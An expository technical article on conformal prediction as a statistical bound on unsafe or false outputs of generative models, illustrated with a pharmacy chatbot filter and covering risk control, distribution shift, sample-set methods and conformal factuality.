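# Conformal prediction as a safety bound on the outputs of generative models

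## How held-out data yields a bound on violations

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error bound to the output of any predictive model, even one that fits poorly. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed a first version in 1998. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the "split" version, which requires training only one model and is more common in practice. Conformal prediction is usually used to put a margin around a prediction. For example, a diagnostic model returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one for at least 95% of patients.

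More recently, researchers have applied the same method to generators, which are learned models that produce text, images, molecules or robot motions, usually by random sampling. Nobody can tell from a large language model's weights how often it will state something false or dangerous. But a company can collect some of its outputs, have people check them, and use the results to set a filter that screens outputs before they reach the user. Conformal methods turn this procedure into a bound on how often the filtered generator will break a stated constraint. The bound holds for any generator and any filter, whether people have checked a few dozen outputs or a million. But it requires an assumption about how the checked cases relate to future ones, and that assumption causes much of the trouble with these bounds in practice.

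### A text generator behind a filter

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a language model that answers customers' questions about medicines. The constraint is that a reply must not misstate a dose, and a reply that does is a violation. A second model reads each question and reply and rates how safe the reply looks, using a number greater than 0 and at most 1. A filter releases the reply if its rating is above a threshold λ. Otherwise it abstains, withholding the reply and passing the question to a pharmacist. Raising λ makes the filter stricter, from releasing every reply at λ = 0 to releasing none at λ = 1.

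The rating model makes mistakes, so the chain cannot rely on its scores alone. It therefore builds a calibration set of n questions from real traffic, each with one generated reply and a pharmacist's verdict on that reply. Neither model has been trained on these cases.

Each case then gets a score S, which is the reply's rating if the reply is a violation and 0 if it is fine. A high score is unsafe because it means a wrong dose got a good rating. S exceeds λ exactly when the reply is wrong and the filter releases it, so a bound on the chance that the next case's score exceeds λ is also a bound on the rate of released violations.

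### The rank argument

The chain first picks a risk level α, the violation rate it is willing to accept. Take α = 0.05. It sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and sets λ equal to the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The claim is that the score of the next case, S₍ₙ₊₁₎, exceeds λ with probability at most α.

When n = 19, k is also 19, so λ is the largest of the 19 calibration scores. The new score exceeds λ only if it is the largest of all 20 scores. If the new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, this happens with probability at most 1/20.

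*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives several forms of the general proof, which extends this idea. Let λ* be the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Adding a number to a list cannot raise its k-th smallest entry, so λ* is at most λ. Whenever the new score exceeds λ, it also exceeds λ*, so it is enough to bound the chance that it exceeds λ*.

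At most n + 1 − k of the n + 1 scores lie strictly above the k-th smallest, whatever their values. Ties can only lower this number. The argument so far uses no probability.

Only the last step uses exchangeability. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Since λ* depends on the n + 1 scores but not on their order, each score then has the same chance of lying above λ*. These n + 1 equal chances add up to the expected number of scores above λ*, which is at most n + 1 − k, so each chance is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The new score is one of the n + 1, so its chance of lying above λ* is also at most α, which completes the proof.

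Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent. The case as a whole has to be exchangeable with other cases. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for conformal bounds on generators, points out that neither the tokens within an answer nor the several answers to one question need to be exchangeable with each other. This matters for how the chain collects its data. If it labelled ten replies to each of 100 questions, it would have 1,000 labelled replies but only 100 cases, because replies to the same question resemble each other and a reply to a new question would not be exchangeable with them.

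The bound holds whatever the quality of the generator or the ratings, but that quality affects how many replies the filter has to withhold. Suppose n = 999 and 80 of the replies misstate a dose. Then k = 950, λ is the fiftieth-highest score, and (barring ties) the filter releases 49 of the 80 wrong replies and withholds 31. A good rating model ranks those 31 near the bottom, so the filter withholds few good replies along with them. If the ratings are random, the bound still holds, but the filter has to withhold about 39% of all replies to catch 31 of the 80 wrong ones. The replies it releases are then wrong as often as before, which the bound permits because it counts violations per question asked, not per reply released. If only 30 of the 999 replies were wrong, λ would be 0 and the filter would release everything.

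### Losses that come in degrees

So far, a dose that is slightly off and a dose that is off by a factor of ten both count as one violation. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no error with a loss, a number measuring how bad the outcome is, and bounds its expected value. In the pharmacy, the loss Lᵢ(λ) could be the severity of the error in reply i if the filter at setting λ releases the reply, and 0 if the filter withholds it or the reply is fine. The bound requires that the loss never exceeds a ceiling B, never rises as λ rises, and is at most α at the strictest setting. It also requires right-continuity, a technical condition about jumps that a threshold filter like this one satisfies.

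The rule is to choose the most permissive λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · (mean calibration loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and to fall back on the strictest setting if no λ qualifies. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The term B/(n + 1) is the most the next case could add to the average loss over all n + 1 cases. The chosen setting, λ̂, therefore keeps that average at or below α whatever the next case's loss is. Exchangeability does not apply directly to λ̂, because λ̂ depends on the calibration cases and not on the new one. So the proof introduces λ′, the most permissive setting that keeps the average of all n + 1 actual losses at or below α. Nobody could compute λ′ in practice, because it depends on the new case's loss, but it treats all the cases alike. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at λ′ equals the expected average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most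 α. The setting λ̂ is at least as strict as λ′, because it must meet the same limit even if the new case has the maximum loss B. Since a stricter filter never raises the loss, the new case's expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

With n = 999, B = 1, α = 0.05, and a loss of 1 for each released violation and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes (number of released violations + 1)/1000 ≤ 0.05, so the calibration set may contain at most 49 released violations. Split conformal prediction gave the same limit above because the two procedures coincide when the loss is yes-or-no. The correction for the unseen case is small here. A naive rule that only capped the violation rate on the calibration set at 5% would also allow 49 violations. With one more calibration case, the naive rule would allow 50 and the corrected condition would still allow 49. The correction matters more in small samples and with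 graded losses.

When the loss is graded, a bound on its expected value does not distinguish frequent slight errors from rare disastrous ones. An average severity of 0.05 can mean a slight error in every reply or a disastrous error in one reply out of twenty. Whoever sets the severity scale decides how many slight errors equal one disastrous error.

The step from λ̂ back to λ′ fails for losses that can rise as the filter gets stricter. For those losses, the same rule can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for them when the chosen setting is stable enough under the removal of a case.

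### What the probability averages over

The theorem's 5% bound is a marginal guarantee. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress, its probability covers every random quantity involved, including the calibration set. Imagine many pharmacy chains, each drawing its own calibration set, setting its own threshold and answering one more question. At most 5% of them release a violation on that question. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular chain's filter, once set, lets through at most 5% violations. A chain whose calibration set happened to contain too few of the deceptive errors may be running a filter with a rate of 6% for as long as it uses that threshold.

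A filter's coverage, the share of future cases with no released violation, depends on which held-out cases were used to set its threshold. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. Each score's percentile in the true distribution of scores is uniform between 0 and 1. When the threshold is the k-th smallest of n held-out scores, the coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). With ties, the coverage is at least as good as this distribution implies, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook.

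For n = 1000 and α = 0.05, k is 951, and the coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution, with a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. So nearly half of all calibration sets of this size leave the chain with a true violation rate above 5%, and roughly one in six with a rate above 5.7%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the chain would have to label four times as many replies to halve it.

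Experiments show the same pattern. In the risk-control paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the expected share of polyp pixels that the model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share was 9.87%, so the bound held without being overly conservative. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 points. Some of that variation comes from testing each split on only 781 images, but a result of 11% at a single hospital would not have been surprising. In an image classification task with 30,000 calibration images and a limit of 5% on the expected loss, measured by graph distance, the mean loss was 4.99% and the standard deviation was 0.11 points.

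The calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the filter actually in use. It bounds the future violation rate with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. To get it, the chain picks a larger k, such that a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ. With n = 1000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this means tolerating 38 released violations in the calibration set instead of 49. The guarantee requires independent cases, and exchangeability alone is no longer enough. Suppose the chain draws n calibration questions in random order from a pool of exactly n + 1, then answers the last one. The rank bound still holds, but the calibration set determines which question is left, so the coverage given the calibration set can be 0 or 1.

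Neither guarantee bounds the violation rate for an individual input or a group of inputs. Suppose one question in ten concerns a child's dose, and the filter releases a violation on half of those questions and on none of the others. The overall violation rate is 5%, and every theorem above still holds.

### Choosing a filter and certifying a generator

The methods so far use calibration data to choose a filter. A regulator may instead want an upper limit on the violation rate of a system as it is, and counting violations is enough to get one. If the system violates the constraint with probability 1% or more, the chance of no violations in 299 independent trials is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. After 299 trials without a violation, the regulator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

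Conformal prediction does not give the same bound for a third of the effort, although it can appear to. Let the score now be the size of the dosing error, as a percentage of the correct dose, and count any error above 10% as a violation. With 99 replies and α = 0.01, k = 99 and the threshold is the largest of the 99 errors. Suppose that error is 6%. The next error exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1%, and the threshold is below the 10% limit, but it does not follow that the generator breaks the 10% rule at most 1% of the time.

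A generator with a true violation rate of 2% still has about a 13.5% chance (0.98⁹⁹) of passing 99 trials without a violation. The marginal guarantee holds for this generator, because the probability of 99 trials without a violation followed by a violation is only 0.135 × 0.02, or 0.27%. But customers who get the generator after it has passed face a violation rate of 2%. The marginal guarantee does not bound that rate, because it averages over all possible calibration sets, including those with violations.

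The inference is sound under the calibration-conditional reading, and it again needs 299 trials. If the threshold is the largest of n errors, the coverage falls below 99% with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The generator is certified if that threshold is below the 10% limit. A generator with a 2% violation rate is now wrongly certified about once in 400 attempts.

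Choosing and certifying can also be done in sequence, on separate data. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, do this for a controller that switches from a normal policy to a learned safe one when a state looks dangerous. They first use conformal prediction to decide when to switch. Then they freeze the combined policy, run it from fresh starting states, and certify whole trajectories. They need the second stage because, as they acknowledge, the first-stage data come from a system that switches at a different point, and the new switching rule leads the system to states other than those in the calibration set. The pharmacy's filter could similarly change the questions it receives in a longer conversation, where a customer who gets no answer rephrases the question.

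### The price of rare harms

A 5% error rate seems too high for wrong doses, but the formula for k limits how much smaller we can make α. If n is smaller than 1/α − 1, then k is larger than n, so there is no k-th smallest score. Only an infinite threshold then satisfies the guarantee, and the filter withholds everything. When n is exactly 1/α − 1, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the filter cannot release any violation in the calibration set. A single wrong reply rated 0.98 then forces it to withhold nearly everything rated below 0.98. The table compares this minimum n with the number of violation-free trials required for certification at 95% confidence.

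| Target rate | Fewest calibration cases for a usable threshold | Fewest violation-free trials for 95% confidence | Expected violations in a million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | 1 |

The last column matters as much as the others. A 1% guarantee may be strict enough for a single consultation, but a service that answers a million questions at that rate should expect about 10,000 wrong doses. When a single occurrence would be a disaster, the tolerable rate is so low that nobody could label enough cases to support it, so a conformal bound on the event itself is of little use. Such a bound suits errors that are frequent enough to count in a sample and mild enough to tolerate at some rate.

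### When deployment differs from calibration

Exchangeability fails when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. If the low-scoring group is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold will be too low for the traffic the filter actually receives. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show such a failure in records of electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell far below 90% for a substantial period as the data drifted.

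The damage has a simple ceiling. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let P be the distribution of calibration cases and Q that of deployment cases, and let the new case be independent of the calibration set. Fix the calibration set, which fixes λ. "The reply is wrong and the filter releases it" is now one definite event, and its probability under Q is higher than under P by at most the total variation distance between them. That is true for every value of λ, so it remains true on average over calibration sets. Under P the average is at most α. Hence

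violation rate at deployment ≤ α + total variation distance between P and Q.

Correia and Louizos (2025) derive the bound in much the same way in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For a loss between 0 and B, the same argument adds B times the distance.

Suppose the chain starts selling a new medicine, 10% of the questions are now about it, and the generator gets every one of these doses wrong in answers fluent enough to be rated near 1. The other 90% of the traffic is unchanged, with a violation rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The distance between old and new traffic is 0.1, so the bound is 15%, just above the true rate. A larger calibration set would not have helped, because the added term does not depend on n.

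In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. If all customers switched from English to Spanish overnight, old and new traffic would be almost perfectly distinguishable, so the total variation distance would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless, even if the generator handled doses equally well in both languages. Measuring the distance between the distributions of scores instead of whole cases removes much of this slack, since a change that doesn't affect the scores doesn't affect the violation rate. Barber and colleagues make this point for their own bound. A threshold filter depends only on whether the score exceeds λ, so it is enough to measure the largest difference in the probability of that event over all values of λ. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger than total variation and often much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*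 (2026) gives coverage bounds in terms of it.

More general bounds don't require independence, but they are looser. Barber and colleagues' bound allows any dependence between the cases. It averages, over the calibration cases, how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when the new case is swapped with a calibration case. For independent data, this average can be nearly twice the total variation distance, so in the example of the new medicine their ceiling would be about 24% instead of 15%. The original risk-control paper has a version that sums the distances over all calibration cases instead of averaging them. With 999 cases at a distance of 0.1 each, it adds 99.9 to the risk level, which makes the bound useless for a loss that is at most 1.

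The harder problem is that the chain does not know the distance. Correia and Louizos call estimating it impractical without access to the two probability densities, and nobody has those for customers' questions and generated replies. Their own replacement requires only samples, and in one version the deployment samples can be unlabelled. But that version requires the score of every possible label, which suits a classifier with a fixed list of classes better than free text. Their main result also bounds the lost coverage averaged over all risk levels from 0 to 1, while a user typically cares about one level.

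If someone knows the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable each case is at deployment than at calibration, they can restore the full guarantee by weighting the calibration cases by that ratio. This would not help the chain with the new medicine, because none of its calibration cases involve that medicine.

### What has to hold

Four assumptions carry these bounds into practice, and the proofs offer no warning when one of them fails.

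Calibration and deployment cases must be exchangeable. This condition fails if the traffic changes, if the calibration set consists of convenient cases, such as questions that staff made up, or if customers learn what gets past the filter and adapt.

The bound requires the system to stay as it was during calibration. A case's score depends on the generator, its sampling settings, the instructions in its prompt and the rating model, so updating any of these changes the distribution of scores even if customers ask the same questions. The old threshold may still work, but the rank argument no longer applies.

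The labels must correctly record whether each output violates the constraint, because the bound applies to the rate of violations the pharmacists marked. If they overlook one wrong dose in five, regardless of its rating, a 5% bound on marked violations allows a true rate of 6.25%. Replacing the pharmacists with an automatic checker saves money, but the checker's labels must also be accurate.

The data used to set the threshold should not also be used to choose the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which someone calibrates two models on the same data and keeps the one with the smaller error on those data. The chosen model loses the coverage guarantee, even though each model had it separately. The loss grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the chain tries 20 equally good rating models whose scores vary independently, calibrates each on the same 1,000 cases at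 α = 0.05, and keeps the one with the most permissive threshold. It has then picked the draw with the highest violation rate out of 20 from the Beta distribution above, and its true violation rate will be about 6.3% on average. Choosing the model on one set of labelled cases and setting the final threshold on another avoids this problem.

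## Returning several outputs so that at least one is acceptable

A filter on single outputs leaves some users with no answer. Another option is to return enough outputs that at least one is probably acceptable. This is close to the usual form of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers.

A diagnostic model can build a prediction set by scoring every diagnosis on a fixed list and keeping those that pass a threshold. Radiology reports can't be handled this way because there are too many possible reports to score. A report can also be correct without matching the radiologist's wording, so the set shouldn't have to contain the reference text itself. Methods for generators therefore replace the exact match with an admissibility function, which returns 1 if an output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. For generated code, the function could check whether the program passes all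 its test cases. These methods draw samples from the generator and calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling.

If every sample had the same known chance p of being acceptable, independently of the others, the rule would need no calibration. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so keeping the error rate at or below α takes ⌈ln α / ln(1 − p)⌉ samples. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that is 7. In practice, p varies from prompt to prompt and is unknown.

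### Calibrating the number of samples

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) draw responses one at a time. They discard a response if the model gives it too low a likelihood or it is too similar to one already kept, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They choose the three thresholds together by testing many combinations on the calibration data, which gives a calibration-conditional guarantee. On chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt, the average error rate never exceeded the target.

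This calibration can require 20 judgements per prompt, which is expensive if doctors make them. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) reduces this number with a method called SCOPE-Gen, which lets whoever checks the outputs stop at the first acceptable one. The method draws a batch of samples, then applies one filter for diversity and one for quality. The final set contains an acceptable output only if the batch contained one and neither filter removed all the acceptable outputs it received. The probability of success is therefore a product of three conditional probabilities, and split conformal prediction can control each one using a separate share of the data.

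On X-ray reports, with 600 calibration cases and a 30% risk level, SCOPE-Gen needed 4.2 checks per case instead of 20, and its sets averaged 7.4 reports instead of 14.4. Even at this lenient level, about a fifth of its calibrations failed because too many cases had no acceptable report within the sampling limit.

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, decide before sampling how many outputs to draw. For each calibration prompt, their method, Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), records the number of samples, K, it took to get an acceptable output. If none of the M samples in the budget is acceptable, it sets K to M + 1. For a new prompt, GPS computes an upper bound on K and uses it to set the number of samples to draw.

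To get this bound, GPS first uses a model trained on separate data to estimate, from the prompt alone, the chance that a sample will be acceptable. The formula above converts that estimate into a first guess at the number of samples. The calibration score is the number of samples by which the guess fell short, or 0 if it was high enough. GPS then adds the usual corrected quantile of these scores to the guess for the new prompt.

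Suppose the budget M is 25 samples, α = 0.1 and the correction is 3 samples. A prompt with an estimated chance of 0.4 gets 5 + 3 = 8 samples, and one with an estimated chance of 0.1 gets 22 + 3 = 25. A prompt with an estimated chance of 0.08 would need 28 + 3 = 31, which exceeds the budget, so GPS abstains.

An abstention counts as a success under the guarantee, since formally the set then contains every possible output. Coverage therefore means little without the abstention rate. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science coding problems, GPS with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 86% coverage at a calibration-conditional risk level of 20%. But it abstained on 56% of the problems, so it returned a set with a working program for only about a third of them. Conformal language modeling found no valid setting for this benchmark at any risk level from 10% to 50%.

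The generator's ability also limits how low an error rate can be guaranteed. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, 25 samples from GPT-4o-mini include a correct answer for about 85% of problems, so no method limited to those samples can guarantee an error rate below about 15% without abstaining. Conformal language modeling abstained on every problem until the risk level reached 20%, whereas GPS could identify the hard problems and abstain only on those.

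Drawing more samples does not always help much. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a single sample was correct about 78% of the time. At a 20% risk level, GPS drew about 20 samples per problem, found a correct answer among them for 81% of problems, and abstained on another 4%. Presumably most of the extra samples repeated the same wrong answer in different words.

### Conf-Gen

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues designed Conf-Gen to cover all these methods. Each case consists of an input, a sequence of generated outputs and, where one exists, a reference answer. A selection rule with a setting λ determines what to return from the sequence, and a higher λ should make the choice more cautious.

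The admissibility function A now assigns the whole selection a score of 0 or more, where higher is better. The score might be 1 if the selection contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, or the share of human raters who approve of an image. Since people can supply the values, the method doesn't need a reference answer or an automatic checker.

The user chooses a target γ for the expected admissibility, which corresponds to 1 − α when A is yes-or-no. Conf-Gen then picks the smallest λ for which

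mean calibration admissibility at λ ≥ ((n + 1)/n) · γ.

This is the conformal risk control rule written for a benefit instead of a loss, so the least the new case can contribute is 0.

With n = 100 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.909, so at least 91 of the 100 calibration cases must be admissible. With 91, the average stays above 90% even if the next case fails (91/101, or 90.1%), but with 90 it would fall to 89.1% (90/101). If the generator produces an acceptable output for only 90 of the 100 prompts within its budget, no finite λ qualifies and the system has to abstain.

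For question answering, Conf-Gen returns answers in the order the model produced them and stops after the first one whose confidence score is above λ. Suppose three answers score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the last is correct. The list includes the correct answer only if λ is at least 0.6. Each of the 100 calibration questions has such a minimum λ, which is infinite if none of its answers is correct. As in split conformal prediction, Conf-Gen uses the 91st smallest of these minimums.

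### A weaker monotonicity condition

Conformal risk control requires that raising λ never makes the result worse for any individual case. A list of answers that grows with λ meets this condition, because adding answers cannot remove a correct one. A system that returns a single output and replaces it as λ rises may violate the condition, because the new output may be worse than the old one.

Conf-Gen requires only that the admissibility of the new case not fall on average as λ rises, where the average is taken given the values of λ̂ and λ′. Here λ̂ is the chosen setting and λ′, as in the proof for conformal risk control, is the setting that also takes account of the new case. An average over all cases would not be enough, because λ′ depends on the new case. A higher λ could raise admissibility in most cases and still lower it in those where λ′ is below λ̂. The proof raises λ from λ′ to λ̂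 in exactly those cases, and it requires that expected admissibility not fall when it does.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues expect the condition to hold if a higher λ helps on average and the new case depends only weakly on the two settings. That is plausible for a large calibration set, where one case barely changes the threshold, but it is an extra assumption about the data that does not follow from exchangeability.

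### Trivia answers and memorised images

For the text experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues calibrated the method on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, with 20 answers to each from the language model LLaMA-13B. On nearly 14,000 test questions, the method met its targets apart from small dips of the kind expected with a finite test set. For targets up to 84%, it also returned shorter lists than conformal language modeling. For targets of 85% or more, no finite threshold qualified, so the lists became as long as possible. Forcing the model to give a different answer each time made the lists longer for a given target, because its first answer is often right and few other answers are.

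The image experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.5, which reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given certain prompts. A language model rewrote each of these prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Stable Diffusion made an image from each version. Conf-Gen returned the first image whose score exceeded λ. The score is higher when the prompt steers generation less, because unusually strong steering is a sign of memorisation. Ten people judged each image, and its admissibility was the share who did not consider it a copy.

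The weaker condition matters here because a more heavily edited prompt could occasionally bring back the memorised image. The bound can also be met trivially by editing the prompt until the image is unrelated to the original request. The raters therefore also marked images that were too different from the original, and the share of accepted images marked this way was small enough for the method to be useful.

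The experiment used only 26 images for calibration and 26 for testing. With 26 calibration images, no finite threshold can attain a target above 26/27, or 96.3%. If the true admissibility is 90%, the average over 26 test images has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, so the test could not have detected a modest shortfall.

### One acceptable output or no unsafe output

In the image experiment, the user sees only one image, so the guarantee covers everything the user sees. When a system returns a list, a guarantee that at least one output is acceptable does not limit how harmful the others can be. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee provides little information about individual responses.

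Suppose each sample is acceptable with probability 30% and violates a safety constraint with probability 2%, independently of the other samples.

| Outputs returned | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Chance that at least one is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33% |

A stronger guarantee of an acceptable output requires a longer list, which is also more likely to contain a violation. Adaptive methods such as GPS also return the longest lists for the prompts the generator handles worst.

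The 18% figure for ten outputs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, which assumes that violations are spread evenly over prompts. If 2% of prompts always produced a violation and the rest never did, only 2% of ten-output lists would contain one. Real generators are probably somewhere in between, and the admissibility guarantee doesn't show where.

The harm from unacceptable outputs in the set depends on what the user does with them. A programmer can run ten suggested functions in an isolated test environment and discard the bad ones, but a patient who reads ten answers about a medicine may act on a wrong one.

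An agent's failed attempt may do damage even if a later attempt succeeds. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also applied Conf-Gen to an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The agent succeeded on about 60% of tasks in a single attempt. Their method guaranteed a success rate of more than 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. An agent that books the wrong hotel and then the right one counts as a success under this admissibility function. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which plan to execute, if any.

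Requiring every output to be safe means changing the admissibility function. Let sₜ be 1 if output t is safe and 0 if it is not. The function for "at least one is safe" is the maximum of the sₜ over the returned outputs, and the function for "all are safe" is the minimum. The minimum over an empty list is defined as 1, because the list contains nothing unsafe.

Adding outputs to a list can lower the minimum but never raise it, the reverse of its effect on the maximum. If a developer put the minimum into the stopping rule above, a higher λ would therefore make the result less safe. If the first output alone were safe in fewer than 91 of the 100 calibration cases, no finite λ would qualify. Unless the developer had programmed the rule to abstain, it would then fall back on the longest possible list, so the least safe generators would return the most outputs.

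The selection rule therefore has to shrink the list as λ rises. It can score each output by how safe it looks and return only those that score above λ. Removing an output never lowers the minimum, so the original monotonicity condition holds for every case. The smallest λ that makes a calibration case admissible is the highest score of any unsafe output in it. With n = 100 and γ = 0.9, Conf-Gen again takes the 91st smallest of these values. Removing individual false claims from an answer works the same way.

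Monotonicity fails again if every output in the list must be safe and at least one must be useful. Suppose the list has an unsafe output with a score of 0.5, a useful safe one with 0.6 and a useless safe one with 0.8. At λ = 0.4 the filter returns all three, and the list fails. At λ = 0.5 the filter removes the unsafe output, and the list passes. At λ = 0.6 it also removes the useful output, and the list fails again. Even the weaker condition fails if a stricter filter causes more lists to fail, by removing their last useful output, than it causes to pass, by removing unsafe ones.

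A developer can get both guarantees by calibrating twice. The developer first sets the safety filter using full lists of, say, ten outputs, so that an unsafe output gets through with probability at most α₁. With the filter fixed, the developer uses separate data to set a stopping rule that leaves the filtered list without a useful output with probability at most α₂. Stopping early only removes outputs, so the safety bound still holds, and both requirements are met together with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂. If the filter removes too many useful outputs, the stopping rule has no valid setting and the system has to abstain. Quach and colleagues similarly calibrate their filter for the parts of an answer on the maximum number of samples, so that it remains valid for any shorter list.

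Making a whole list safe is much harder than making one output safe. If each output independently has a 2% chance of being a violation, a filter on single outputs has to catch half of the violations to bring the rate down to 1%. For lists of ten, it has to clean up about 95% of the lists that contain a violation to bring the share of such lists down to 1%. Labelling lists for safety also takes more work. A checker looking for one acceptable output can stop at the first one, but has to check all ten to confirm that a list contains no violation, as is the case for about 82% of these lists.

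## Removing false claims from a language model's answer

Conformal factuality deletes the doubtful claims from a language model's answer and bounds the probability that the remaining text contains a false one. A long answer makes many separate claims, so it can easily contain an error even when each claim is probably true. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is true with probability 95%, independently of the others, all 20 are true only 36% of the time. A filter that withheld every answer with an error would therefore withhold most long answers, although nearly all their claims are true.

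*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method. It treats an answer as a prediction set containing all statements that imply the answer. The answer is correct if this set contains the full truth. For example, if the full truth is that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because the full truth implies it. Removing details makes the answer vaguer and the set larger, so a conformal threshold can determine how much detail to remove.

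### One answer with five claims

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy chain's model how much ibuprofen an adult can take at once. To use the reply for calibration, the chain uses a language model to split it into claims that each make sense on their own. A second model rates how likely each claim is to be true, and a pharmacist marks each one true or false.

| Claim | Rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
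| Ibuprofen relieves pain. | 0.95 | true |
| An adult can take 200 to 400 mg of ibuprofen at once. | 0.85 | true |
| An adult can take the next dose of ibuprofen after two hours. | 0.70 | false |
| Taking ibuprofen with food can reduce stomach upset. | 0.60 | true |
| Ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. | 0.30 | false |

The filter keeps the claims rated above a threshold λ. The score of the whole reply is the lowest λ at which every surviving claim is true. At λ = 0.60 the filter keeps the first three claims, including the false one about the next dose. At λ = 0.70 it keeps only the first two, which are both true. The score is therefore 0.70, the highest rating of any false claim. A high score is unsafe because it means a false claim looked convincing. A reply with no false claims scores 0. At 0.70 the filter also deletes the true claim about food, which is rated lower than one of the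 false claims.

The chain scores n replies in this way and sets λ to the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. It then removes every claim rated λ or lower from a new reply, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose. The filtered reply contains a false claim exactly when the reply's score exceeds λ, and by the rank argument the probability of this is at most α. Each reply counts as one case, however many claims it makes.

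With 99 calibration replies, λ is the 90th smallest score at α = 10%, the 95th at 5% and the largest at 1%. Suppose these scores are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and a new reply makes the same five claims with the same ratings. At 10% the filter keeps the first two claims, which answer the question. At 5% it keeps only the statement that ibuprofen relieves pain, and at 1% it keeps nothing. All three results count as successes under the guarantee.

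The proof covers the list of surviving claims. It applies to the final prose only if the model that joins the claims neither adds nor drops anything, so Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list alongside the text.

### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and join the surviving claims. Their best method of rating a claim was to generate five more answers to the same prompt and count how many contained it, on the theory that correct claims are more likely than invented ones to recur.

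The researchers took 50 prompts each from FActScore, which asks for short biographies, Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and MATH. They labelled every claim themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels in earlier work. On the biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed around half of the claims. On the other two datasets, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

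At the 80% target, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, rather than simply removing every claim from the difficult ones. In the biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, it removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations but kept the account of his career.

Over 1,000 random splits into 25 prompts for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers closely followed the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That spread is unsurprising with so few prompts. With 25 calibration prompts, the method also has no usable threshold for any α below 1/26, or about 3.8%.

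Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker requirement, that a chosen share of the surviving claims be true. They found that it gained little.

### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

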